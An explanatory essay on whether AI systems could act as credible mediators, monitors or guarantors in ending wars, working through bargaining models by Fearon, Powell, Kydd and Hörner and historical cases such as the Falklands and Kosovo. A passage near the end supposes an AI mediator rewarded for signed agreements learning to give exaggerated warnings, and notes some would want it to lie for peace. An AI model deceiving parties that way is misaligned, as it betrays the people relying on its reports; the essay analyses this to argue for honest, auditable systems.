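# Could advanced AI serve as a credible neutral party in ending conflicts?

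## Why wars are hard to end and what a third party can add

A third party is anyone outside a conflict who helps to end it or keep it from restarting. Governments, the United Nations, churches and private individuals have all done this work, with mixed results. Diplomats and researchers now ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do part of it, such as carrying offers between enemies or monitoring a ceasefire line. Software has no territory to gain, though the people who build and run it have interests of their own. Whether it could help depends on what keeps enemies from settling, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of that.

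### Why a costly war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to accept at the start whatever terms finally end it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops leaders from doing so. The question is just as pressing in the middle of a war, since a settlement would spare both sides further losses.

In his illustration, two players can split $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to either player. Every split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 is therefore better for both than fighting. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to war, and B prefers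 to leave A any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between those two numbers, and its width is the sum of the two costs. The result holds only if leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide the prize finely.

Fearon set aside two other explanations of war. Leaders may be irrational, or they may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought the second explanation was very important in practice, and Powell (2006) formalized it in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A faction in power may choose to fight because victory would help it keep office, even though the country as a whole loses. A third party who only improves the bargaining between two governments does not remove that motive.

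### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose each player in the $100 game feels sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. Such optimism is a common but incomplete explanation of war, because two rational people with the same facts should arrive at the same odds. The disagreement must therefore come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't. If they pooled what they knew, the bargaining range would reappear.

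The two sides do not share what they know because each has a reason to bluff. A government that claims it will fight over a province gets better terms if its rival believes the claim, whether or not it is true. The rival knows this and discounts the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Anyone can make them without penalty, so they persuade only when the speaker has some reason to be truthful. Fearon showed that in a simple model of a crisis, letting one side announce what it would fight for generally leaves the risk of war unchanged.

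He found the pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan had the same difficulty convincing its opponent, but of its strength rather than its resolve (a side's willingness to fight rather than accept given terms). Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have gained from correcting the Russian estimate, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and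 revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan.

A side that wants to be believed must therefore do something a bluffer would avoid. It can mobilise troops, sign an alliance or stake its leaders' reputation at home. Such acts are informative because they expose that side to loss or danger, but for the same reason they can bring on the war they were meant to prevent. Fighting can also be a signal, as when a small nation fights a hopeless war to show that it is hard to subdue.

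### Promises that do not bind

Honesty would not be enough to end a war, because a side may be unable to bind itself to a promise that it will later have reason to break. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They understand each other perfectly, but without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone.

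The most serious cases arise when power is shifting. Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 anew in each of five periods. A war causes each side a one-time loss of 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for all remaining periods. In the first period, side B has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and side A has a 0.4 chance. From the second period on, side A's chance rises to 0.8.

War now gives B 5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.9 and A 5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9. A lasting 60/40 split in B's favour would give them 3.0 and 2.0, so both prefer it. But once the second period comes, A could get 4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 3.1 by fighting over the remaining 4, so it can demand that much in return for not fighting. B would keep 0.9. Even if A gave B the entire first-period prize, B could expect no more than 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from peace.

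| Outcome | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A lasting 60/40 split | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Peace now, new demands from the second period | at least 3.1 | at most 1.9 |

So B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, although both sides can see an agreement they would prefer to war and neither has misjudged or concealed anything. In Fearon's account, this fear drives preventive war.

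Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could win by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace saves. In the example, the amount A could win by force grows from 1.9 to 3.1, a rise of 1.2, while peace saves only the 0.2 that the two sides would spend on war. A much smaller shift would also lead to war, because B attacks whenever it expects A's chance of winning to rise above 0.55.

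He argued that the same mechanism lies behind several seemingly different kinds of war. When striking first is a great advantage, a side that holds its fire gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A side that gives up a mountain pass or a river line may face a stronger opponent in the next talks. AI may itself cause such shifts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the United States could do if rivals feared that powerful AI would give it a decisive military advantage and that it would use that advantage against them. The United States would find it hard to make a believable promise of restraint if rivals were very confident of both, but if they remained unsure, reassurance measures might keep their fear below the level that leads to preventive war.

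Commitment problems also explain long wars better than secrets do. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, in the count Powell uses, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, the combatants usually know each other's tactics and determination quite well, yet they keep fighting. More knowledge can even make war more likely. As British leaders grew surer of what Hitler wanted in the late 1930s, they concluded that they could not live with it. "I don't see any way of accommodating him," the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote days before the war. This weakens the hope that a mediator, human or machine, could end a long war by clearing up misunderstandings.

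Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing accounts of the commitment problem did not meet the historian Geoffrey Blainey's demand that a theory of why wars start also explain why they stop. If B attacks because A is growing more powerful, something in the fighting must remove that cause, or the parties will have the same reason to fight when the shooting pauses.

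### Stakes that the sides cannot divide

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy place, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon accepted that this could logically explain war but doubted that it explains much in practice, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

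Powell argues that indivisible stakes are one more commitment problem. Say A would capture an indivisible city with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of its value. War is then worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and a reason to ignore the result. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

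### Four jobs for a third party

A mediator carries information between the sides and proposes terms but cannot impose them. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) lists among the mediator's tasks communication, clarifying the issues, drafting proposals and looking for areas of agreement. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 gave a mediator's proposals "exclusively the character of advice". Private information is the obstacle a mediator can reduce. In July 1914, someone the German government trusted might have told it that the Russians meant what they said. A mediator may also find a trade the parties had missed. In the five-period example, though, a mediator has nothing to reveal.

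An arbitrator gives a decision that the sides have agreed in advance to treat as binding. In disputes between states, the parties choose arbitrators, who settle the matter finally and on the basis of law, according to the reference work Oxford Public International Law. A mediator has more freedom because diplomatic methods can take account of any relevant circumstance, as the legal scholar Lapidoth points out. Arbitration suits a stake that the sides cannot divide, because it picks one outcome without a battle, but it does not give the loser a reason to comply.

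Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* recounts that the two governments agreed in 1971 to binding arbitration under the British Crown. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case, and the 1977 award gave all three islands to Chile. In January 1978 Argentina declared the award "insuperably null and void", according to the official record of the case. By December both countries' armed forces were on full alert. Pope John Paul II then sent an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, who shuttled between the capitals, and within two weeks both governments had signed a renunciation of force. They signed a treaty in 1984, after six years of mediation in which nobody could impose a settlement. Mediation should not get all the credit, because Argentina's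 military rulers had raised serious objections to the Pope's proposal in 1981, and the final settlement came only after an elected president had replaced them.

A monitor reports whether the sides are keeping an agreement. Once they have signed, each side has new private information about its own conduct, and a monitor makes that conduct harder to hide. A monitor can also warn of an attack, which helps where striking first gives an advantage, because an attack the victim sees coming gains the attacker less. But a report changes behaviour only if someone acts on it. In the five-period example, A makes its new demand openly, so a monitor would only record it.

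B needs a guarantor, a third party that penalizes breaking an agreement, by force or other means. Under the 60/40 split, A would receive 1.6 over the last four periods, against 3.1 from war, so a penalty of 1.5 would take away its reason to fight. With a more careful bargain, in which B took the whole prize in the first period and A took slightly more than half from then on, a penalty just above 1.0 would be enough. That is still ten times the damage A would suffer from the war itself. The rising side can sometimes reduce the penalty needed by giving up part of its new strength.

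One outsider often does several of these jobs. Peacekeepers began by observing ceasefire lines and troop withdrawals, and later took on disarming fighters, training police and, in some missions, enforcement. In *Pitfalls and Prospects in the Peacekeeping Literature*, Fortna and Howard (2008) concluded from the statistical and comparative studies available at the time that peacekeeping missions help keep the peace.

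### Neutral, credible and competent

People who propose AI as a peacemaker tend to begin with its neutrality. A neutral (or "unbiased") third party has no preference between the possible terms of a settlement. Diplomats distinguish this from impartiality. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) asks mediators to treat all parties fairly and to have no material interest in the outcome. It adds that impartiality is not the same as neutrality, because a UN mediator usually has a duty to uphold certain universal principles. For example, a mediator who refuses to propose terms that breach international law has a preference between terms, but may still treat both delegations fairly.

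Credibility is separate from neutrality. A side finds a third party credible when it thinks the third party has reason to tell the truth or keep its promises, and being neutral does not provide that reason. A mediator who only wants the killing to stop, whatever the terms, has a motive to tell each side that the other is ready to fight on, whether or not that is true. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) set out this problem in a formal model. The problem is plainer for a guarantor, because enforcement costs money and sometimes risks lives, and an outsider with no stake in the result may have little reason to carry it out.

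Finally, competence is knowing the facts and having the skill to use them. A monitor can be right every time and still fail to persuade a side that suspects its opponent's ally controls the sensor feed. AI systems have improved fastest in competence, but a high score on a negotiation or forecasting test doesn't show that a system is neutral or credible.

### What this means for an AI

The title question, then, is really four questions, and an AI could do well on one and fail another.

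An AI system could commit to erasing any secret that a party reveals to it, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes as a possible advantage over people. A human envoy cannot forget secrets at will and may accidentally reveal one years later. A government such as Japan's in 1904 might have found such a system useful, but it would first have needed grounds to believe that the erasure was real and that the system's makers had not designed it to favour Russia.

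An AI third party may not be able to gather enough information. Cameras can record troop movements but not a government's resolve, and governments guard the most useful military facts most closely. Gathering information is especially hard when the agreement concerns AI itself. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that checking compliance would mean intruding on states' military and economic secrets.

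An AI agent might make promises hold by serving as a commitment device, carrying out a step that its owner agreed to earlier, under conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. It can do this only with what it controls, such as money in an account or a weapon that will not fire without its approval. In the five-period example, an AI adds no penalty, however well it reasons, if it controls nothing that A values.

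A settlement is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people bound by it accept that it was made by a process with the right to make it. The United Nations treats consent as a condition of mediation and warns that the armed parties at the table may not represent the wider public. Argentina's government rejected an award by five international judges even though it had agreed to the procedure. Six years later, Argentine voters approved the treaty that came out of the Pope's mediation in a non-binding referendum.

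## The Falklands and Kosovo: is a neutral mediator believed?

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas, from Britain. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. In a last attempt, he sent an envoy to meet alone with the junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri. The envoy told him in Spanish that without a settlement the British would fight, and that the United States would support them. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, and Argentina lost the war that followed.

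A similar warning seemed to work in 1999. Serbia had rejected a peace deal for Kosovo at talks in Rambouillet, France, and its forces had begun driving the Albanian population out of the province. NATO's bombing of Serbia continued into June. Then Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. "We told Milosevic that he needed to take a ground attack seriously," a Russian source said afterwards. Milosevic accepted NATO's latest terms.

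In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, although he tried to act impartially because he thought an honest broker had to be neutral. Someone who wants Argentina to leave the islands has reason to say that Britain will fight even if it won't, so Galtieri learned nothing from Haig's warning. Russia was Serbia's friend and would have told Milosevic to hold out if NATO had been bluffing, so he had reason to believe its advice to give in. More surprisingly, Kydd claims that Haig would have done no better if he had been neutral.

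Both cases have other explanations. Kydd cites Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia's preferences were by then no longer aligned with Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion was not important. If so, Milosevic may have given in because of the bombing, or because the visit showed him that he had lost his last powerful ally. Galtieri's answer is also ambiguous. Kydd notes that a leader can be so sure of an opponent's weakness that no mediator's information would change his decision, and Galtieri sounds like such a leader. The two cases illustrate Kydd's argument well, but support for it has to come from the model and from larger samples.

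### The bargaining game

Two players in Kydd's model, a holder and a challenger, divide something worth 1. The holder already has most of it and would rather keep things as they are than fight, as Argentina would once its troops were on the islands. The challenger may be willing to fight for more. Chance first sets the challenger's cost of fighting, which only the challenger knows. The mediator then gets a clue about that cost, though the clue may be wrong, and tells the holder whether the challenger is likely to fight. The holder makes one offer, and the challenger accepts it or goes to war.

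As in Fearon's model, war is worth a side's chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. That is *p* − *c*<sub>1</sub> for the holder and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>2</sub> for the challenger, who accepts any offer at least that large. The challenger's cost *c*<sub>2</sub> is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *k*. Under the status quo, the holder keeps a share *s*.

Kydd illustrates the game with *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.6, *k* = 0.4 and *c*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3. The status quo leaves the challenger 0.4. Half of all possible challengers have costs below 0.2 and would rather fight than accept that. Every challenger would accept an offer of 0.6, while an offer of 0.4 would concede nothing and carry a 50% risk of war. Without a mediator, the holder does best by keeping *p* + (*k* − *c*<sub>1</sub>)/2 = 0.45 and offering 0.55. Only challengers with costs below 0.05 reject that offer, so the risk of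 war is 12.5%.

Now add a mediator whose clue is wrong 40% of the time. If the holder believes her, the estimated chance that the challenger is willing to fight moves from 50% to either 40% or 60%. Writing *h* for the chance that the challenger would accept the status quo, the share the holder tries to keep is

½ × [ (*h* / (1 − *h*)) × (*s* − *p*) + *s* + *p* − *c*<sub>1</sub> ].

This gives an offer of 0.50 when *h* is 0.6 and about 0.583 when *h* is 0.4. The table shows what happens when the mediator reports her clue truthfully and when she reverses it. In both cases, the holder believes her.

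| The mediator's clue | What she tells the holder | Offer to the challenger | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably won't fight | Probably won't fight | 0.50 | 20% |
| Probably won't fight | Probably will fight | 0.583 | 3.3% |
| Probably will fight | Probably will fight | 0.583 | 5% |
| Probably will fight | Probably won't fight | 0.50 | 30% |

Whatever the clue, war is less likely if the mediator says that the challenger will fight. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore always say so. The holder knows this, so the holder ignores her warning even when it is true and offers 0.55, the same as without a mediator.

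### How much bias honesty requires

A mediator who also cares about the terms has something to lose by lying, because a false warning makes the holder give away more than necessary. In Kydd's model, her payoff is β times the holder's share, minus a cost if there is a war (also 0.3 in his example). A neutral mediator has a β of 0. One with a β of 1 values every outcome exactly as the holder does, and one with a negative β favours the challenger.

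When a mediator's clue is that the challenger probably won't fight, whether she reports it truthfully depends on β, the weight she gives to the holder's share. If β is 1, telling the truth is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.42 to her and lying is worth about 0.406, so she tells the truth. If β is 0, the truth is worth −0.06 and the lie −0.01, so she lies. The two are equal at a β of about 0.78. Above a β of about 1.38, she cares so much about the holder's share that she would hide real evidence of danger to discourage a concession that the holder would want to make. The holder can rely on whatever she reports only if β is between those two limits.

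The bias a mediator needs depends heavily on how much she knows. Under Kydd's formulas, the lower limit would be about 0.17 if her clue were wrong 10% of the time instead of 40%, and it would fall to zero only if she were never wrong. A well-informed mediator needs only a mild preference for the holder because she is usually right when she thinks the challenger is bluffing, so saying so honestly rarely leads to war.

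The quality of the mediator's information also determines whether her honesty reduces the risk of war. With the poor clue, the overall risk stays at 12.5%, the average of 20% and 5%, even if she is honest and trusted. The holder benefits by conceding slightly less on average. With the better clue, the overall risk falls to 5%. Kydd's general statement that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict is therefore too strong, since it doesn't hold in his own example when the clue is poor.

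Kydd leaves open where the mediator's clue comes from, but it can't come only from what the parties say. If the challenger knew that the mediator would trust it and that the holder would trust the mediator, it would bluff to her. She therefore needs her own sources, such as intelligence reports or long acquaintance with the parties. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are harder to fool and more effective. Kydd thinks this makes good mediators rare. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but those years also made him partial to Britain and therefore useless to Argentina.

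### Vouching for an enemy's good faith

Besides warning one side about the other's resolve, a mediator may also have to persuade each side that the other will keep its word. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) reached a different conclusion about bias in that setting. Kydd had set out the game in an earlier draft, *The Honest Broker* (2005).

Two enemies must each decide whether to carry out a deal. Each gets 1 if both comply and 0 if neither does. A side that cheats while the other complies gets *b*, which only that side knows, and the victim loses *a*. A side whose *b* is above 1 will cheat. Others will comply if they are confident enough that the other side will too. For instance, with a *b* of 0.7 and an *a* of 0.2, a side complies if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to. The mediator has some evidence about both sides and can vouch for either one or warn against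 it.

A mediator who cares only about reaching cooperation vouches for both sides whatever she knows, so neither believes her. One who favours side A can be honest with A about B, because she does not want A cheated. But B knows she would vouch for A regardless of the evidence. In a single round, a mediator can be honest with both sides only if she would rather see the deal collapse than see either side cheated. Kydd traces this impartial but not neutral attitude to a preference for a middle settlement, combined with harm from war that is not too great.

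Diplomats rarely describe themselves this way. George Mitchell, the American who chaired the Northern Ireland talks, recalled assuring the parties that "my only interest was to be helpful". Kydd points out that a mediator with literally no other interest could not build trust.

The result changes when a mediator works repeatedly. Suppose that parties never again hire a mediator who vouched for a side that went on to cheat. If she values future assignments enough, she will be honest even if she is neutral or somewhat biased, but not if her bias is strong enough. Kydd suggests that this could apply to the United Nations and to the Scandinavian countries that specialise in mediation. It applied much less to President Clinton at the Israeli-Palestinian talks at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought a huge reward and another chance of that size was unlikely.

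Reputation is less help with warnings like Haig's, that an enemy will fight. If a mediator vouches for a side that then cheats, the victim finds out. But if her warning is false and the listener gives way, nobody learns that the enemy would not have fought, so she could build a good record while giving false warnings.

### Other routes to honesty

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) is the reply closest to Kydd's own terms. It presents a similar model and concludes that impartial mediators will generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if her preferred outcome lies between the two settlements under discussion. Such a mediator has a reason not to push either side too far, much like the mediator in Kydd's later article. Kydd observes that a mediator who cares only about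 avoiding war is ineffective in both models.

*A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, keeps Kydd's 2003 game and his definition of bias but adds a penalty for lying. The penalty grows with the size of the lie and the chance of exposure. Once exposure is likely enough, even a mediator with a β of zero tells the truth. They expect democracies to face the greatest risk of exposure, because a free press and an opposition look into what their diplomats say. In 1852, for example, the US Senate demanded to see the instructions given to an American envoy who was mediating between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, and the *New York Times* printed them in full. The instructions told him to remain neutral and also when to threaten Haiti with a blockade.

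Crescenzi and colleagues studied territorial, maritime and river disputes in the Americas from 1816 to 2001. They found that democracies stepped in as third parties more often than other states did, and succeeded more often. But democracy is only a stand-in for the chance of exposure, and democracies differ from other states in many ways.

*Biased Mediation*, another theoretical paper, considers which mediators the parties would accept. When secrets matter a great deal, they accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too large, and she can then be just as effective as an unbiased one. She gives her favourite a larger share and compensates the other side with a better chance of a peaceful settlement. In this case, the degree of bias affects how much each side gets but not how often they reach peace.

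### The record of past mediations

Researchers who studied past conflicts reached different results depending on the kind of war and how they measured bias. Rauchhaus examined disputes between states, using a data set that rates third parties' bias on a five-point scale based on factors such as aid, public statements and past relations. Impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones. Mediation aimed at the parties' private information also did better than other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

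Two older studies that Kydd cites lean the other way. Christopher Gelpi examined crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a state challenging the status quo fared worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that a mediator can persuade an ally to make concessions. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats to move their allies. Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston studied 364 mediation efforts after 1945 and found more success when the mediator came from the same bloc as the parties.

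Evidence from civil wars also favours partisan mediators. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) summarised his own tests on data from 1989 to 2003, in which mediators with a history of supporting the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. Menninga (2024) reviewed the same work in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* and reported that mediators who favoured the rebels had no such effect.

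In Svensson's comparison, settlements reached with help from rebel-biased mediators were more likely than those reached with neutral mediators to include a share of political power and security guarantees from outsiders. Government-biased mediators more often obtained amnesties for the government's side and a division of power by territory. As a group, biased mediators did better than neutral ones at securing power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and outside guarantees, all of which earlier research had linked to lasting peace. However, the amnesties let people who abused human rights go free.

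Svensson argues that government-biased mediators succeed because they help solve a commitment problem, rather than because they share private information. A settlement gives rebels recognition and power that the government fears they will misuse, and a mediator friendly to the government can reassure it. In Kydd's mechanism, by contrast, the mediator persuades the side she favors that its enemy will fight. Svensson also thinks neutral mediators can be useful, for example by starting talks or bringing in a partisan mediator who can finish them. In the late 1980s, Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which helped the United States, Israel's main supporter, become a peace broker.

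A mediator who tries to be neutral may still look biased. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers take part in the Sri Lankan peace process, because talks between such unequal sides would hardly have worked otherwise. Treating both sides identically would have favoured the stronger one, but many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that Norway was on the rebels' side.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as bias. According to Menninga, Burcu Savun (2008) distinguished between the strength of a mediator's tie to one side and the difference between its ties to the two sides, and argued that the difference matters more for results. A mediator with strong ties to both sides would be biased on the first measure but balanced on the second.

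Menninga applied a similar idea to teams of mediators. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to bring about an agreement, but only if the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil war mediation by international organizations from 1975 to 2004, similarly found that organizations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed disinterested.

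None of these samples is random. Warring parties tend to turn to mediators in the hardest cases, which makes mediation look less effective than it is. Mediators also choose which disputes to enter. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues from qualitative evidence that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in, and that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. If he is right, we can learn little from the historical record about what the mediators who stayed out could have done.

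More basically, these studies measure ties and outcomes, not whether anyone believed a warning. A government with close ties to one side can usually also cut off that side's aid or weapons, so the side may concede because it trusts the message or because it fears losing support. The civil war results therefore weaken the case for neutrality without confirming Kydd's reason for doubting it. An outsider with only information to offer, as an AI system would be unless someone gave it more, cannot count on repeating the success of partisan governments.

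### What follows for an AI mediator

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to mediate and rewards it whenever the parties sign an agreement. The system would then have the same goal as Kydd's peace-only mediator. Training would favour any statement that leads to signatures, including exaggerated warnings about the other side's resolve, even if nobody intended the system to deceive. A government that knew about this training would have good reason to ignore the warnings, however good the system's information was.

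Kydd's 2006 result assumes that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty. That assumption would not hold for a system trained to report its evidence honestly, even when a lie would make peace more likely. His earlier article set aside economists' theories of mediators bound to a fixed protocol, because such a protocol sometimes requires the mediator to let talks fail despite knowing enough to save them, which no human peacemaker would do. Software might follow the protocol even then.

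In the example above, an honest system would have to tell the holder that the challenger is probably bluffing, and accept a 20% risk of war when a lie would have cut it to 3.3%. Some developers, and much of the public, would want it to lie. But a system that makes an exception when the stakes are high is no longer credible in those cases.

The parties must also know that the system is honest, because doubt weakens the effect of its warnings. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 50% chance that the system reports its evidence truthfully and a 50% chance that it warns of war whatever the evidence. A warning then raises the holder's estimate that the challenger will fight from 50% to about 53%, instead of to 60%. The holder's offer rises from 0.55 to about 0.563, compared with 0.583 if the warning were fully trusted. The holder can still believe a report that the challenger is bluffing, because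 a system designed to secure peace even by lying would never issue one.

Parties could come to trust an AI mediator through its track record, since one system might handle many more disputes than any human envoy. But most of those disputes would be small, and good conduct in commercial quarrels is weak evidence of how the system would act in a war. The record might also come from an older version of the model. And as with human mediators, the record would not reveal false warnings that the parties believed and acted on.

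The possibility of exposure could also make a mediator credible. A developer could publish the system's instructions, as the *New York Times* did with the envoy's in 1852, and outside experts could check the model for hidden loyalties to anyone other than its declared principals. It would also help to compare what the system told each side with the evidence it had at the time. That comparison needs a record, which conflicts with one of the advantages claimed for AI mediators, that they could erase the secrets they hear. Erasing everything would also remove the proof of any lies the system told.

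Kydd's first model suggests giving up on neutrality. A government might believe a warning from a system built by its own ally, much as Milosevic may have believed Chernomyrdin. Menninga's results suggest pairing that system with one the other side trusts. Each side's trusted system would still need good information about the other side, which has strong reasons to deny that system access.

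## Computer and AI mediators in laboratory bargaining

Kydd's mediators are hard to believe because they decide what to say after they learn the facts. Economists have studied another kind of mediator, who announces a rule in advance and follows it whatever she hears. She can be neutral and needs no information of her own. The idea comes from Roger Myerson, and *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applied it to war.

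### A rule that hides weakness

Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each side is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which it is. War leaves a fraction *θ* of the prize, and equally matched sides can each expect half of that. A strong side beats a weak one with probability *p*, so war between them is worth *pθ* to the strong side and (1 − *p*)*θ* to the weak one. Hörner and colleagues assume that *pθ* is more than ½, because otherwise both sides would always accept an equal split.

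Each side tells the mediator privately whether it is strong or weak. She then proposes a split or withdraws. War follows if she withdraws or if either side refuses the split. She has no money to add to a deal, and she knows only the odds and what the two sides tell her. Her one advantage is that she can commit to a rule that both sides know.

Suppose *q* is ½, *θ* is 0.7 and *p* is 1. A strong side that fights a weak one gets 0.7 and the weak side gets nothing, while equals get 0.35 each. Always proposing an equal split would fail, because a strong side expects ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.525 from fighting, more than the half it is offered. The following rule has the lowest risk of war.

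| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side with probability 5/8, otherwise 0.5 each |
| Both strong | Proposes 0.5 each with probability 1/2, otherwise withdraws |

For this to work, a weak side must do at least as well by admitting weakness as by bluffing. Let *m* be the chance that unequal reports lead to the unequal split, and *a* the chance that two reports of strength lead to a proposal. The condition is

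(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q* × [*m*(1 − *pθ*) + (1 − *m*) × ½] ≥ (1 − *q*) × [*m* × *pθ* + (1 − *m*) × ½] + *q* × [*a* × ½ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*θ*].

In the example, an honest weak side gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.375 on average against a strong one. A weak side that bluffs gets 0.625 against a weak opponent but only 0.25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator withdraws and it loses everything in the war. Both strategies average 0.4375, so bluffing gains nothing.

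A strong side must also be willing to accept an equal split. When the mediator proposes one, the strong side can't tell whether its opponent is also strong or is a weak side that the rule is protecting. Given the odds in the table, the opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak. Fighting is then worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the proposed split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse.

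War therefore happens only when both sides are strong and the draw goes against them, which is 12.5% of disputes. If the two sides announced their strength to each other instead, a strong side would insist on 0.7 whenever its opponent admitted weakness. That would make bluffing more tempting, and to deter it, talks between two sides that both claimed to be strong would have to collapse four times in five. The risk of war would rise to 20%.

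When strong sides are rarer, direct talks could in theory do as well as the mediator. With *q* at 1/3, a strong side offered half would suspect its opponent was weak, and would fight. The mediator then has to withdraw after every pair of "strong" reports and after a quarter of the unequal ones. The risk of war rises to 22%, even though fewer sides are strong, because a bluffer is more likely to meet a weak opponent.

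### Why she does as well as an arbitrator

Hörner and colleagues compared this mediator with an arbitrator who can enforce a split once both sides have agreed to take part. In the example, the best arbitrator would give a strong side 0.625 against a weak one. This award must be enforced, because the strong side would then know that its opponent was weak and would rather fight for 0.7. The mediator instead proposes 0.7 five times in eight and 0.5 three times in eight, which also averages 0.625. The strong side accepts each proposal voluntarily, and the risk of war is the same as with the arbitrator.

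This equivalence holds when private information is the obstacle to a deal, but not when the obstacle is that the sides can't commit to keeping one. The game ends when both sides accept, so neither can return a year later with a bigger army and new demands. In the five-period example from the first section, an arbitrator's power to enforce a deal would matter a great deal, and this mediator's rule would not help.

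A mediator's value also depends on what each side keeps secret. Hörner and colleagues point out that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator over direct talks when the sides were hiding their costs of war rather than their chances of winning. A rule like this one might have suited Russia and Japan in 1904, when the two disagreed about their relative strength, but it offers less when each side is unsure how much loss the other will bear.

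### The wars the rule allows

Suppose both sides have reported that they are strong, and the draw requires the mediator to withdraw. She knows that each side would prefer 0.5 to the 0.35 it can expect from war, so she will be tempted to propose the equal split anyway, and Kydd thought only an automaton would resist.

If the sides expected her to give in, though, the rule would stop working. A weak side that bluffed would get 0.5625 on average instead of 0.4375, so every weak side would claim to be strong and the reports would be useless. The most peaceful proposal left would be to offer 0.7 to one side and 0.3 to the other without knowing which was stronger. Her attempt to prevent the last eighth of wars would then lead to war in half of all disputes. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a commitment to withdraw, a mediator may be no better than direct talks.

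This is the strongest theoretical argument for using a machine, because it could follow the rule where a person would not. Both sides could also read the rule beforehand. The program would only make proposals according to published odds and would not have to vouch for any evidence.

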